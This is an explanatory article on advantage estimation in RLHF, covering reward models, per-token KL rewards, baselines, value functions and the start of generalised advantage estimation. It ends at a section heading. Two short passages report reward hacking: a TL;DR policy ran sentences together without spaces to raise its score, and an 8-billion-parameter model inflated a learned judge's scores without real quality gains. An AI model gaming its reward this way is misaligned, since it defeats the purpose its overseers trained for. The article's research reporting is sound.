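# Advantage estimation in RLHF: baselines, the learned value model and generalised advantage estimation

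## How RLHF trains a language model and rewards each token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and RLHF adjusts the probabilities of those tokens. Training makes a token more likely in the same context if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one. The difference between the actual and expected results is the token's advantage. An RLHF system has to estimate this advantage because people judge whole responses, not individual tokens.

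Early applications of RLHF were often in control problems, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method then spread to summarisation and instruction-following, and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The classic recipe has three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. Then they collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses, and train another network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this recipe, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with comparisons and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

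Many of the details in later code come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using about 65,000 human comparisons. Readers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only had supervised training. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) published an open reproduction of the pipeline and documented more than twenty choices that were in the original code but not in the paper. Most of the settings below come from that reproduction.

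### Text generation as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe text generation in these terms in the usual way. The situation, or state, at step $t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens generated so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The decision is the next token, $y_t$. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model with parameters $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible next token in a given state.

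Once the policy has picked a token, nothing else is left to chance. The next state is the old state with the new token appended. (In a board game an opponent would now move; in a robot the motors might slip.) When the policy picks the end-of-text token, a special token that marks the end of a response, the episode is over and no further reward can arrive. All the randomness therefore sits in the sampling of tokens, and the probability of a whole response of $T$ tokens is a product:

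$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product over tokens into a sum, so a penalty on the whole response can be split among its tokens.

Training aims to raise the expected sum of rewards over the response. Reinforcement learning can shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, but RLHF usually sets $\gamma = 1$, so a reward 500 tokens away counts as much as one at the next token. Lambert explains that this is because RLHF is concerned with the quality of the completed response rather than of any single token.

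The same fact has led some researchers to treat the entire response as a single decision with a single reward, rather than as a chain of token-level decisions. Both descriptions have the same objective. Algorithms with a learned value model use the token-level description, which allows a different advantage at each token.

### The reward model

The reward model is a language model whose output layer is replaced with a small linear layer. This layer outputs one number instead of probabilities over the vocabulary: the score $S_\phi(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\phi$ denotes the network's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues initialised their reward model from their supervised summarisation model and gave the new layer random weights.

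People supply comparisons, not scores, so the training needs a bridge from one to the other. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, provides it. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing response $y_c$ over response $y_r$ depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(S_\phi(x, y_c) - S_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

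Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the pairwise loss, averaged over the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(S_\phi(x, y_c) - S_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The gradient is therefore large for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and small for pairs that it already separates well. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so it leaves their zero point undefined. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

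Throughout RLHF, the policy is trained to increase the reward model's score, which is a rough proxy for human preference. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the reward models ranked validation pairs in the human order 63% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion, where guessing would give 50%. The validation set was hard, with summaries from many more sources than the training data. People do not fully agree on such pairs either, and the researchers in the 2020 project agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons.

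### Four networks and one training step

An RLHF run with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for updating the policy) uses four large networks. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by what they do and whether training changes them.

| Network | What it produces | During policy training |
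|---|---|---|
| Policy | a probability for each possible next token | updated |
| Value model | a prediction, at every token, of the reward still to come | updated |
| Reward model | one score for the finished response | frozen |
| Reference model | the original policy's probability for each token | frozen |

The reference model is a copy of the policy from just before reinforcement learning. The value model, often called the critic, approximates the value function, which is the sum of rewards the current policy would collect on average if it finished the response from a given state. The value model often starts as a copy of the reward model, and in the TL;DR work it was the same size as the policy.

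Besta and colleagues explain why the reward model stays fixed during RLHF while the value model keeps training. The reward model defines the policy's goal, so changing it during training would change what the policy is trained to do. The value model predicts how well the *current* policy will do. As the policy changes, its typical responses and their scores change too, and the value model must be updated to keep its predictions accurate.

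At the start of a training step, the policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, one token at a time, and the system stores the log-probability of each sampled token. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 responses, each at most 53 tokens long.

Next the system scores the finished texts. The reward model takes each prompt and response and returns a single score. The reference model takes the same text and returns the log-probability it would have given each token. Neither model generates text, so both can process all positions of a response at once instead of one at a time, as in sampling.

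The value model also makes one pass over each response and gives a prediction at every position. The system computes a reward for each token from the scores and the two sets of log-probabilities. It then computes an advantage for each token, usually by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a formula that combines observed rewards with the value model's predictions.

The parameters change only at this stage. Training adjusts the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, while a clipping rule in PPO's objective discourages large changes from a single batch. It also moves the value model's predictions towards the returns estimated from the batch. The TL;DR reproduction made four passes of updates over each batch before discarding it and sampling a new one. A full run covered a million responses, or about 1,950 rounds of this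 loop.

### The policy gradient in its simplest form

How can a reward for a finished text change the probability of a word in the middle of it? Nobody can differentiate the reward with respect to the word, since tokens are discrete and there is no such thing as a slightly different one. The policy gradient goes around the obstacle by differentiating the probability of the word instead. The identity behind it is $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, which follows from the chain rule. Applied to the expected reward, it turns the gradient of an average over all possible responses into an average that can be estimated from sampled ones. Lambert writes the simplest useful version as

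$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $r_k$ is the reward at token $k$, and $G_t$ is the return, the sum of the rewards from token $t$ to the end of the response. The return leaves out rewards before $t$ because a token cannot affect earlier rewards. Including them would add noise without changing the average.

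The formula has two factors. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make this token more likely in this state. The return sets the size and sign of that change, so a large positive return pushes the token's probability up strongly and a negative return pushes it down. Because the responses are sampled from the policy, they appear in the batch in proportion to their probability on average, and the formula needs no separate weight for it.

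The last layer of the policy network gives each token in the vocabulary a raw number, called a logit, and the policy converts these logits into probabilities. If the sampled token had probability 0.2, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. With respect to any other token's logit, the gradient is minus that token's probability. With a return of 2, the update raises the sampled token's logit in proportion to 1.6 and lowers all the others. If the sampled token had probability 0.99, the same return would raise its logit in proportion to only 0.02. Most of the learning therefore happens where the policy spread its probability over several tokens or sampled an unlikely one.

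When each token's weight is the plain return $G_t$, a good final score raises the probability of every token in the response, including the bad ones, so the method needs many samples to tell good tokens from bad. Replacing $G_t$ with the advantage is meant to reduce the number of samples needed. The rest of the formula stays the same.

### Building the reward for each token

The reward model gives one score per response, yet the sum above has a reward at each token. Most of those rewards come from the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. It takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, writes the per-token reward in two cases:

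$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \, \ell_t & \text{for } t < T \\ S_\phi(x, y) - \beta \, \ell_t & \text{for } t = T \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \quad \ell_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The log-ratio $\ell_t$ is positive when the policy gives the token more probability than the reference model does, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *Back to Basics* (2024) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe the same arrangement, in which the score arrives at the end and the penalty is spread over the tokens. Since log-probabilities add along the response, the rewards sum to the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole response, which is how Stiennon and colleagues wrote their reward. When the penalty is split this way, the part due to an unusual token counts against that token and the ones before it, but not the ones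 after it.

For example, suppose a response has four tokens, the last of which is the end-of-text token. Let $\beta$ be 0.05, the reward model's score be 1.0, and the tokens' log-ratios be 0.4, 1.0, −0.2 and 0.8.

| Token | Log-ratio | KL part | Score | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.02 | – | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.05 | – | −0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.97 |
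| 4 (end of text) | 0.8 | −0.04 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A log-ratio of 1.0 means that the policy gives the second token 2.7 times the probability it had in the reference model, which reduces the token's reward by 0.05. The third token is less likely than it was in the reference model, so it receives a small bonus. The penalty on a single token can be negative even though the divergence cannot, because the divergence is the average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the policy, and individual log-ratios can be positive or negative. The total reward is 0.90, or 1.0 minus 0.05 times the summed log-ratio of 2.0.

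The log-ratio depends on the policy's parameters, but implementations treat the rewards as constants when they compute the gradient. This leaves out a term that averages to zero as long as the responses come from the current policy, so the omission does not bias the gradient.

Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It rewards the policy for keeping some variety in its outputs, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. The penalty coefficient is typically small. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also used 0.05, after trials between 0.01 and 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It kept the coefficient fixed during training, as most recent implementations do, whereas earlier code adjusted it during the run.

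A small $\beta$ can fail to keep the policy close to the starting model. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs in the TL;DR reproduction ended at a divergence of around 50 and 85 from that model. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.3 points, but both runs scored high enough that their total reward still exceeded that of the other runs. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces.

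Some early code also rescaled the rewards before computing advantages. Whitening usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The version used for rewards, which goes back to OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, then adds the mean back, so only the spread changes. Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward whitening in the TL;DR reproduction. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often, but among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without it did about equally well.

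The four-token example suggests how the shortening could happen, though it is a guess that this explains the measured effect. If the four tokens are treated as a batch, their rewards have a mean of 0.225 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and whitening turns them into −0.35, −0.42, −0.28 and 1.95. Three rewards that were close to zero are now clearly negative, because subtracting the mean before dividing pushes every ordinary token's reward below zero, and adding the mean back afterwards is not enough to offset this. When the average reward is positive, each extra token then lowers the policy's total reward.

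### Why the score comes from the end-of-text token

A reward model has an output at every position of the text, but the outputs before the end-of-text token mean very little. The pairwise loss compares only the end-of-text outputs of two responses, so training doesn't directly constrain the outputs anywhere else. Huang and colleagues printed the outputs along one summary from their 1-billion-parameter policy. The outputs run from −4.87 at the first token, through values such as −7.04 in the middle, to 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, which is the summary's score. In every response they looked at, outputs at positions other than the end-of-text token were almost always negative.

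Any special token could do this job if the training data use it consistently. Code usually finds the position by looking for the first padding token (the filler that brings all texts in a batch to equal length) and stepping back one token. A common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token as padding. But the earlier supervised training ignores padding, so it also ignores the true endings, and the model does not learn to stop.

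Every system caps the length of responses, so some are cut off before the policy produces an end-of-text token. The reward model has no valid score for these responses. Huang and colleagues give them a constant −1 instead, which they call the EOS (end of sequence) trick. They suspect but cannot confirm that the 2020 project did the same, because its released model always ends its summaries in under 48 tokens. If the response in the four-token example lacked the token, its last reward would fall from 0.96 to −1.04.

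The constant also teaches the policy to finish in time. How strongly it does so depends on how −1 compares with the real scores. The reference summaries average 0, so −1 is a moderately bad score but far from the worst possible. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to one properly finished summary from the supervised model. Running into the cap would score higher than a summary like that, so the penalty encourages finishing only once the policy's finished responses regularly score above −1.

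### Rule-based rewards and runs without a KL penalty

Many recent runs that train models to reason replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The loop of sampling, assessing and updating stays the same, and Besta and colleagues treat the checker as one more way to carry out the assessment stage.

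Many of these runs also set $\beta$ to zero. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) does so as its main setting and cites other recent work for the practice, and Lambert reports that many reasoning adaptations of RLHF code switch the penalty off entirely. He attributes this to correct answers being hard to fake, which leaves the policy less to exploit and makes the penalty less necessary. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers who drop the penalty also argue that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. The practice is not universal. The same paper says the objective behind DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open reasoning model from early 2025, includes a KL penalty, although Lambert's lecture lists R1 among the runs without a reference model.

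A penalty weight of zero has also become a default in some work with learned judges, where the argument from hard-to-fake answers does not apply. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained against a learned judge and showed severe reward hacking, meaning that the judge's scores rose without a matching rise in quality according to a stronger judge. The policies behaved in much the same way at every penalty weight tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. The test covered only one judge and one base model, but its result agrees with a 2023 study of over-optimisation by Gao and colleagues, and it makes the second purpose that the 2020 paper gave for the penalty look less secure than the first.

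In the four-token example with a checker and no penalty, a right answer gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the return is 1 at every token. If the answer is wrong, every return is 0. Every token in a response now has the same return, so the rewards can't be used to distinguish one token from another.

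## Why the reward is compared with a baseline

The simplest policy gradient weights each token by its return. This gives the right update on average, but a single sample can push the policy the wrong way, because a return of 5 makes the sampled tokens more likely even if the policy usually gets more. Subtracting a baseline, a number close to the usual return, removes much of this noise. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard account, in which the baseline is a reference point for centring the rewards. The subtraction doesn't change how much the rewards vary, but it makes the gradient estimates vary less.

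### A choice between two responses

Suppose the policy can give only two responses to a prompt, A and B, and has a single parameter, the logit $\theta$. It picks A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and B otherwise, so at $\theta = 0$ each has probability 0.5. The reward is 6 for A and 5 for B. The expected reward is $5 + \sigma(\theta)$, which has a slope of 0.25 at $\theta = 0$, so training should raise $\theta$ and make A more likely.

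The training algorithm has to estimate this slope from samples. Each estimate is the reward multiplied by the gradient of the sampled response's log-probability. This gradient is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Sampled response | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| B | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
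| Mean | | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | | | 2.75 | 0 |

Without a baseline, neither estimate is close to the true slope. If the policy samples B, the update lowers $\theta$ and makes the worse response more likely. The errors cancel over many samples only because A raises $\theta$ slightly more than B lowers it. The average of ten samples still has the wrong sign 38% of the time, and it takes 121 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the slope.

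With a baseline of 5.5, the weights are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Sampling B now makes B less likely, and one sample of either response gives the exact gradient. A real prompt has far more than two possible responses, so some noise always remains.

### Why the average gradient does not change

Let $b$ be a baseline for the state $s_t$. Its average contribution to the gradient at token $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = b \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b \sum_{v} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

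The first step writes the average as a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The second uses the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$ again. The probabilities sum to 1 for all parameter values, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The first step also moves $b$ outside the sum, which is possible only if $b$ is the same for every token. A baseline $b(v)$ that depends on the sampled token leaves the term $\sum_v b(v) \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$, which is generally not zero. Suppose the baseline in the example is 5.5 when the policy samples A but 4 when it samples B. B's estimate becomes $(5 - 4) \times (-0.5) = -0.5$, the mean falls to −0.125, and training makes the better response less likely. A perfect prediction of each response's reward is also useless as a baseline, because with 6 for A and 5 for B, both estimates are zero and the policy does not change.

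Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, state the general condition as their Proposition 1. They consider estimates of the form

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{Q}_t - b_t$$

The first part, $\hat{Q}_t$, may use everything that happens from step $t$ onwards, as long as it equals the true expected return on average for the given state and action. The baseline $b_t$ may be any function of the states up to and including $s_t$ and of the actions before $a_t$. The gradient estimate is then unbiased. (With a discount below 1, it is unbiased for the gradient of the discounted problem, but at RLHF's usual $\gamma = 1$ this is the true gradient.)

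For a language model, the baseline may therefore use the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not the token it helps to judge or any later text, which depends on that token. Within these limits, even a very inaccurate baseline does not bias the gradient, although it adds noise. A baseline that averages the rewards of several responses to the same prompt breaks this condition slightly if the average includes the response being judged. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resulting bias to be on the order of $1/N$ for $N$ responses.

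The proof also requires that the tokens come from the current policy. Training on older responses violates this requirement, with consequences described at the end of this section.

### Reward scores have no natural zero

A baseline matters especially in RLHF because the absolute level of a reward model's scores carries almost no information. Since the pairwise loss depends only on score differences, adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to every score leaves it unchanged:

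$$\big[S_\phi(x, y_c) + f(x)\big] - \big[S_\phi(x, y_r) + f(x)\big] = S_\phi(x, y_c) - S_\phi(x, y_r)$$

The human comparisons therefore do not determine whether the responses to a prompt should score around 5 or around −40, and the level can differ from prompt to prompt. In practice, the level depends on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights of the output layer.

Huang and colleagues trained each size of their reward model with four random seeds. The table gives the validation results, where ± marks the standard deviation over the seeds.

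| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 | 62.8% ± 0.2 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 | 66.9% ± 0.3 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate, but their mean scores differed widely. At 2.8 billion parameters, the mean score varied more across seeds than a typical model's scores varied across responses, so a score of 3 could be excellent under one seed and ordinary under another.

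Huang and colleagues set the zero point as Stiennon and colleagues did. They scored every reference summary in the supervised dataset, then adjusted the bias of the reward model's output layer to subtract the mean score. A score of 0 then means "as good as the average human summary", which makes scores easier to read and compare across runs.

A single shift cannot correct offsets that differ between prompts, though. For one Reddit post, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the human summary at −1.66 and a PPO policy's summary at 2.87. The human summary may be poor, or all scores for that post may run low. Comparisons between summaries of the same post can't distinguish between these explanations.

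Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline by that constant. If both rewards in the two-response example rise by 100, the estimates without a baseline become 53 and −52.5. Their mean is still 0.25, but their standard deviation rises to 52.75. Raising the baseline by 100 as well cancels the change. A shift in the reward model's scores changes the average gradient only when training mixes those scores with a fixed number, such as the −1 for unfinished responses.

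### From a constant baseline to the value function

The simplest baseline is one number for all prompts. *Back to Basics* recommends the moving average of all rewards seen during training as a strong choice that needs no extra parameters. Subtracting this average removes any reward offset that all prompts share but leaves the differences between them.

To see the effect, we can add a second prompt whose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and give each prompt its own logit, set to zero. The true gradient is 0.25 for each prompt, and the average reward over the two prompts is 3. The table gives the standard deviation of the gradient estimates.

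| Prompt | Rewards | No baseline | Constant baseline of 3 | Each prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 and 5 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Second | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The constant baseline reduces the noise on the first prompt but increases it on the second, whose rewards were already close to zero. Both responses to the first prompt get positive weights and both responses to the second get negative ones, so the weights mostly reflect how high rewards tend to be on each prompt. Using a baseline of 5.5 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second removes that difference.

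The same problem arises within a response. Suppose the two rows are now two states that the policy can reach from a single prompt. The first token leads to either state with equal probability, and the second token determines which of the two rewards in that row the policy receives. The average reward for the prompt is 3. If the policy reaches the first state and then picks the worse second token, the return is 5, which is 2 above the prompt's average, so a per-prompt baseline reinforces both tokens, including the bad one. With a per-state baseline, the second token is compared with 5.5, the average return from the first state, and gets a weight of −0.5.

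This per-state average is the value function. In terms of the return $G_t$, the standard definitions are

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t, y_t\big], \qquad A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected return if the next token is $y_t$ and the policy samples every later token. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage. All three depend on the current policy, as the superscript $\pi$ indicates.

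In the example, the first token has an advantage of $5.5 - 3 = 2.5$ because it leads to the better state. The bad second token has an advantage of $5 - 5.5 = -0.5$. They sum to 2, the return minus the value at the prompt. The advantages in any response sum to this difference because each token fully determines the next state. They divide the difference between the actual and expected return among the tokens responsible for it.

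In every state, the advantages of the possible actions average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. Schulman and colleagues point out that an update weighted by the advantage therefore makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely, as a policy update should.

The true advantage is unknown in RLHF and has to be estimated. The simplest estimate is the observed return minus the value, $G_t - V^\pi(s_t)$. This estimate is correct on average, but it is very noisy in a response of several hundred tokens because it includes the randomness of every token sampled after $y_t$. Generalised advantage estimation reduces this noise by using value predictions in place of some of the later rewards. Those predictions come from the value model, which Li and colleagues describe as notoriously difficult to train for language models.

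### The baseline with the lowest variance

According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting by the advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance". It falls short of the lowest because a baseline affects the estimates more at some tokens than at others. Let $u = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. The variance of the estimate $(G_t - b)\,u$ is $\mathbb{E}[(G_t - b)^2 \|u\|^2]$ minus the squared length of the true gradient, which doesn't depend on $b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

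$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \, \|u\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2\big]}$$

This too is an average of the returns, but it weights each one by the squared length of the gradient. The value function gives all samples the same weight. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write the relation between the two as

$$V^\pi = b^* - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(G_t, \|u\|^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2\big]}$$

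The two baselines are equal if the size of the gradient is unrelated to the return. In the two-response example, they are both 5.5 while A and B are equally likely. If A's probability rises to 0.8 later in training, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, so a sample of B counts 16 times as much as a sample of A in the formula for $b^*$.

| Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Mean | Standard deviation |
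|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | −4.0 | 0.16 | 2.08 |
| Value function, 5.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lowest variance, 5.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The value function removes about 99% of the variance here. It is also higher than $b^*$. Chung and colleagues expect this to be typical, because the gradients of good actions shrink as those actions become likely, which makes the covariance negative.

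Calculating $b^*$ exactly would need the length of the gradient for every sampled token, and so a separate backward pass through the network for each one. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the gradient with respect to the logits, whose squared length follows directly from the policy's probabilities:

$$\hat{w}_t = 1 - 2\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)^2$$

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 0.08 and 1.28, again a ratio of 16. The method adds up these weights from the start of each response to the current token, then uses the totals to take a weighted average of the returns of several responses to the same prompt. Each position therefore has its own baseline, although the responses may be in very different states by then. This baseline minimises a simplified version of the variance, because the full expression takes too much computation.

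The experiments cover single-turn reasoning and reasoning with tools. With this baseline, groups of four responses per prompt performed as well as groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens. Runs with ordinary group averages often learned well for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly grew and performance collapsed, while runs with the new baseline stayed stable.

### What a baseline changes besides the variance

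Chung and colleagues show that two baselines with equal variance can lead to very different learning. A baseline therefore does more than reduce noise, which is the only purpose the textbook account gives it.

The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at $b^*$, so baselines equally far above and below $b^*$ give the same variance. In the two-response example at equal probabilities, baselines of 4.5 and 6.5 both produce estimates with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. But 4.5 is below both rewards, so the update makes the sampled response more likely, while 6.5 is above both, so the update makes it less likely. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal. A committal policy can settle on a mediocre action before it has tried a better one enough times.

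Chung and colleagues tested this on bandits, problems with a single choice among a few actions. Most of their results use natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how much a parameter change alters the policy's probabilities. In a bandit, this divides the update by the sampled action's probability. One bandit had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the worst action about 88% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with the baseline 0.5 below the lowest-variance baseline $b^*$ settled on the second-best action, as did some runs with $b^*$ itself. All the runs with the baseline 0.5 above $b^*$ reached the best action, and so did all the runs with the value function as the baseline. They also proved that in this bandit $b^*$ fails with positive probability, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards succeeds with probability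 1 despite its higher variance.

A test in a grid of four rooms gave similar results. The best goal, in the furthest room, was worth 1, and nearer goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6. Low baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner, and with a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance one, the policy got stuck without reaching any goal. Higher baselines led to higher returns but never quite to the best policy.

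*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the value function works well as a baseline for natural policy gradient. The variance is unbounded with or without a baseline, so variance reduction cannot explain the difference between success and failure. The outcome depends on how quickly the policy concentrates on an action that it happens to sample repeatedly.

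Without a baseline and with positive rewards, each sample of an action raises its logit by at least a fixed amount. If the policy samples the same action $t$ times in a row, the probability of all other actions shrinks exponentially in $t$, and there is a positive chance that the policy never samples any of them again. With the value function as the baseline, the weight on the repeated action's updates shrinks as its probability grows, because the expected reward approaches that action's own reward. Its logit grows only like $\log t$, and the probability of the other actions falls no faster than $1/t$, which is just slow enough to guarantee that the policy eventually samples them. Mei and colleagues prove that, with this baseline, the policy converges to the best one with probability 1 and the remaining shortfall in reward decreases in proportion to $1/t$.

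A policy can take a long time to move away from a suboptimal action. In one simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which was worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. With very noisy rewards, the policy took about eight million updates to leave that action.

These proofs do not apply directly to RLHF. They assume natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues also assume exact values, whereas an RLHF policy shares its parameters across all tokens and uses learned values. For plain policy gradient on a two-action bandit, Chung and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best action, although in their experiments a low baseline could still keep it stuck for a long time.

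The effect of the sign is more general because it follows from the update rule. A value model whose predictions are too low makes the sampled tokens more likely regardless of their quality, and one whose predictions are too high makes them less likely. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages, which removes an error common to the whole batch but not errors that differ between prompts.

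This also makes the results of Li and colleagues harder to interpret. Their baseline differs from a group average in its level as well as its variance, so better performance alone does not show that lower variance caused the improvement. However, they also measured steadier gradients, which supports their explanation.

### Baselines for responses from an older policy

Training often uses responses from a slightly older policy, because generation runs in parallel with the updates or because the system uses each batch more than once. Without a correction for this, the baseline changes the average update as well as its noise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that for responses from a policy $\mu$, a constant baseline $c$ adds the term $-c \, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ to the loss. A positive baseline therefore pushes the trained policy $\pi$ away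 from $\mu$, and a negative one pulls it towards $\mu$. The gradient of this term is zero when the two policies are the same, which agrees with the proof above.

Suppose the policy in the example now gives A a probability of 0.8, but trains on samples drawn when that probability was 0.5. The true gradient is 0.16. Without a baseline, the average update is −1.4, which would make the better response less likely. With a baseline of 5.5, the average update is 0.25. Multiplying each sample's update by the ratio of the sample's new probability to its old one restores the correct average for any baseline. For a whole response, however, this ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens and can vary enormously.

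Some methods deliberately lower the baseline when training on old data. AsymRE, for example, uses the mean reward minus a constant as its baseline, so that good responses count for more. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that this is equivalent to adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the older policy's responses. Lowering the baseline therefore keeps the policy closer to the older one when the samples are old, although it makes the policy commit faster when they are fresh.

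Le Roux and colleagues object that such a baseline gains its stability by partly ignoring bad responses, which limits how much the policy can learn from them. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a modest benefit from an AsymRE-style baseline on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base. The average score rose from 46.4 to 48.5, but the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks.

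## How generalised advantage estimation turns rewards into advantages

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$ of a response with the value model's predictions $V(s_1), \dots, V(s_T)$ to reduce the noise in the observed return, and gives one advantage per token. The system calculates these advantages once per batch. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the rewards, including their KL part, then stay fixed while the updates change the policy.

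### The TD residual

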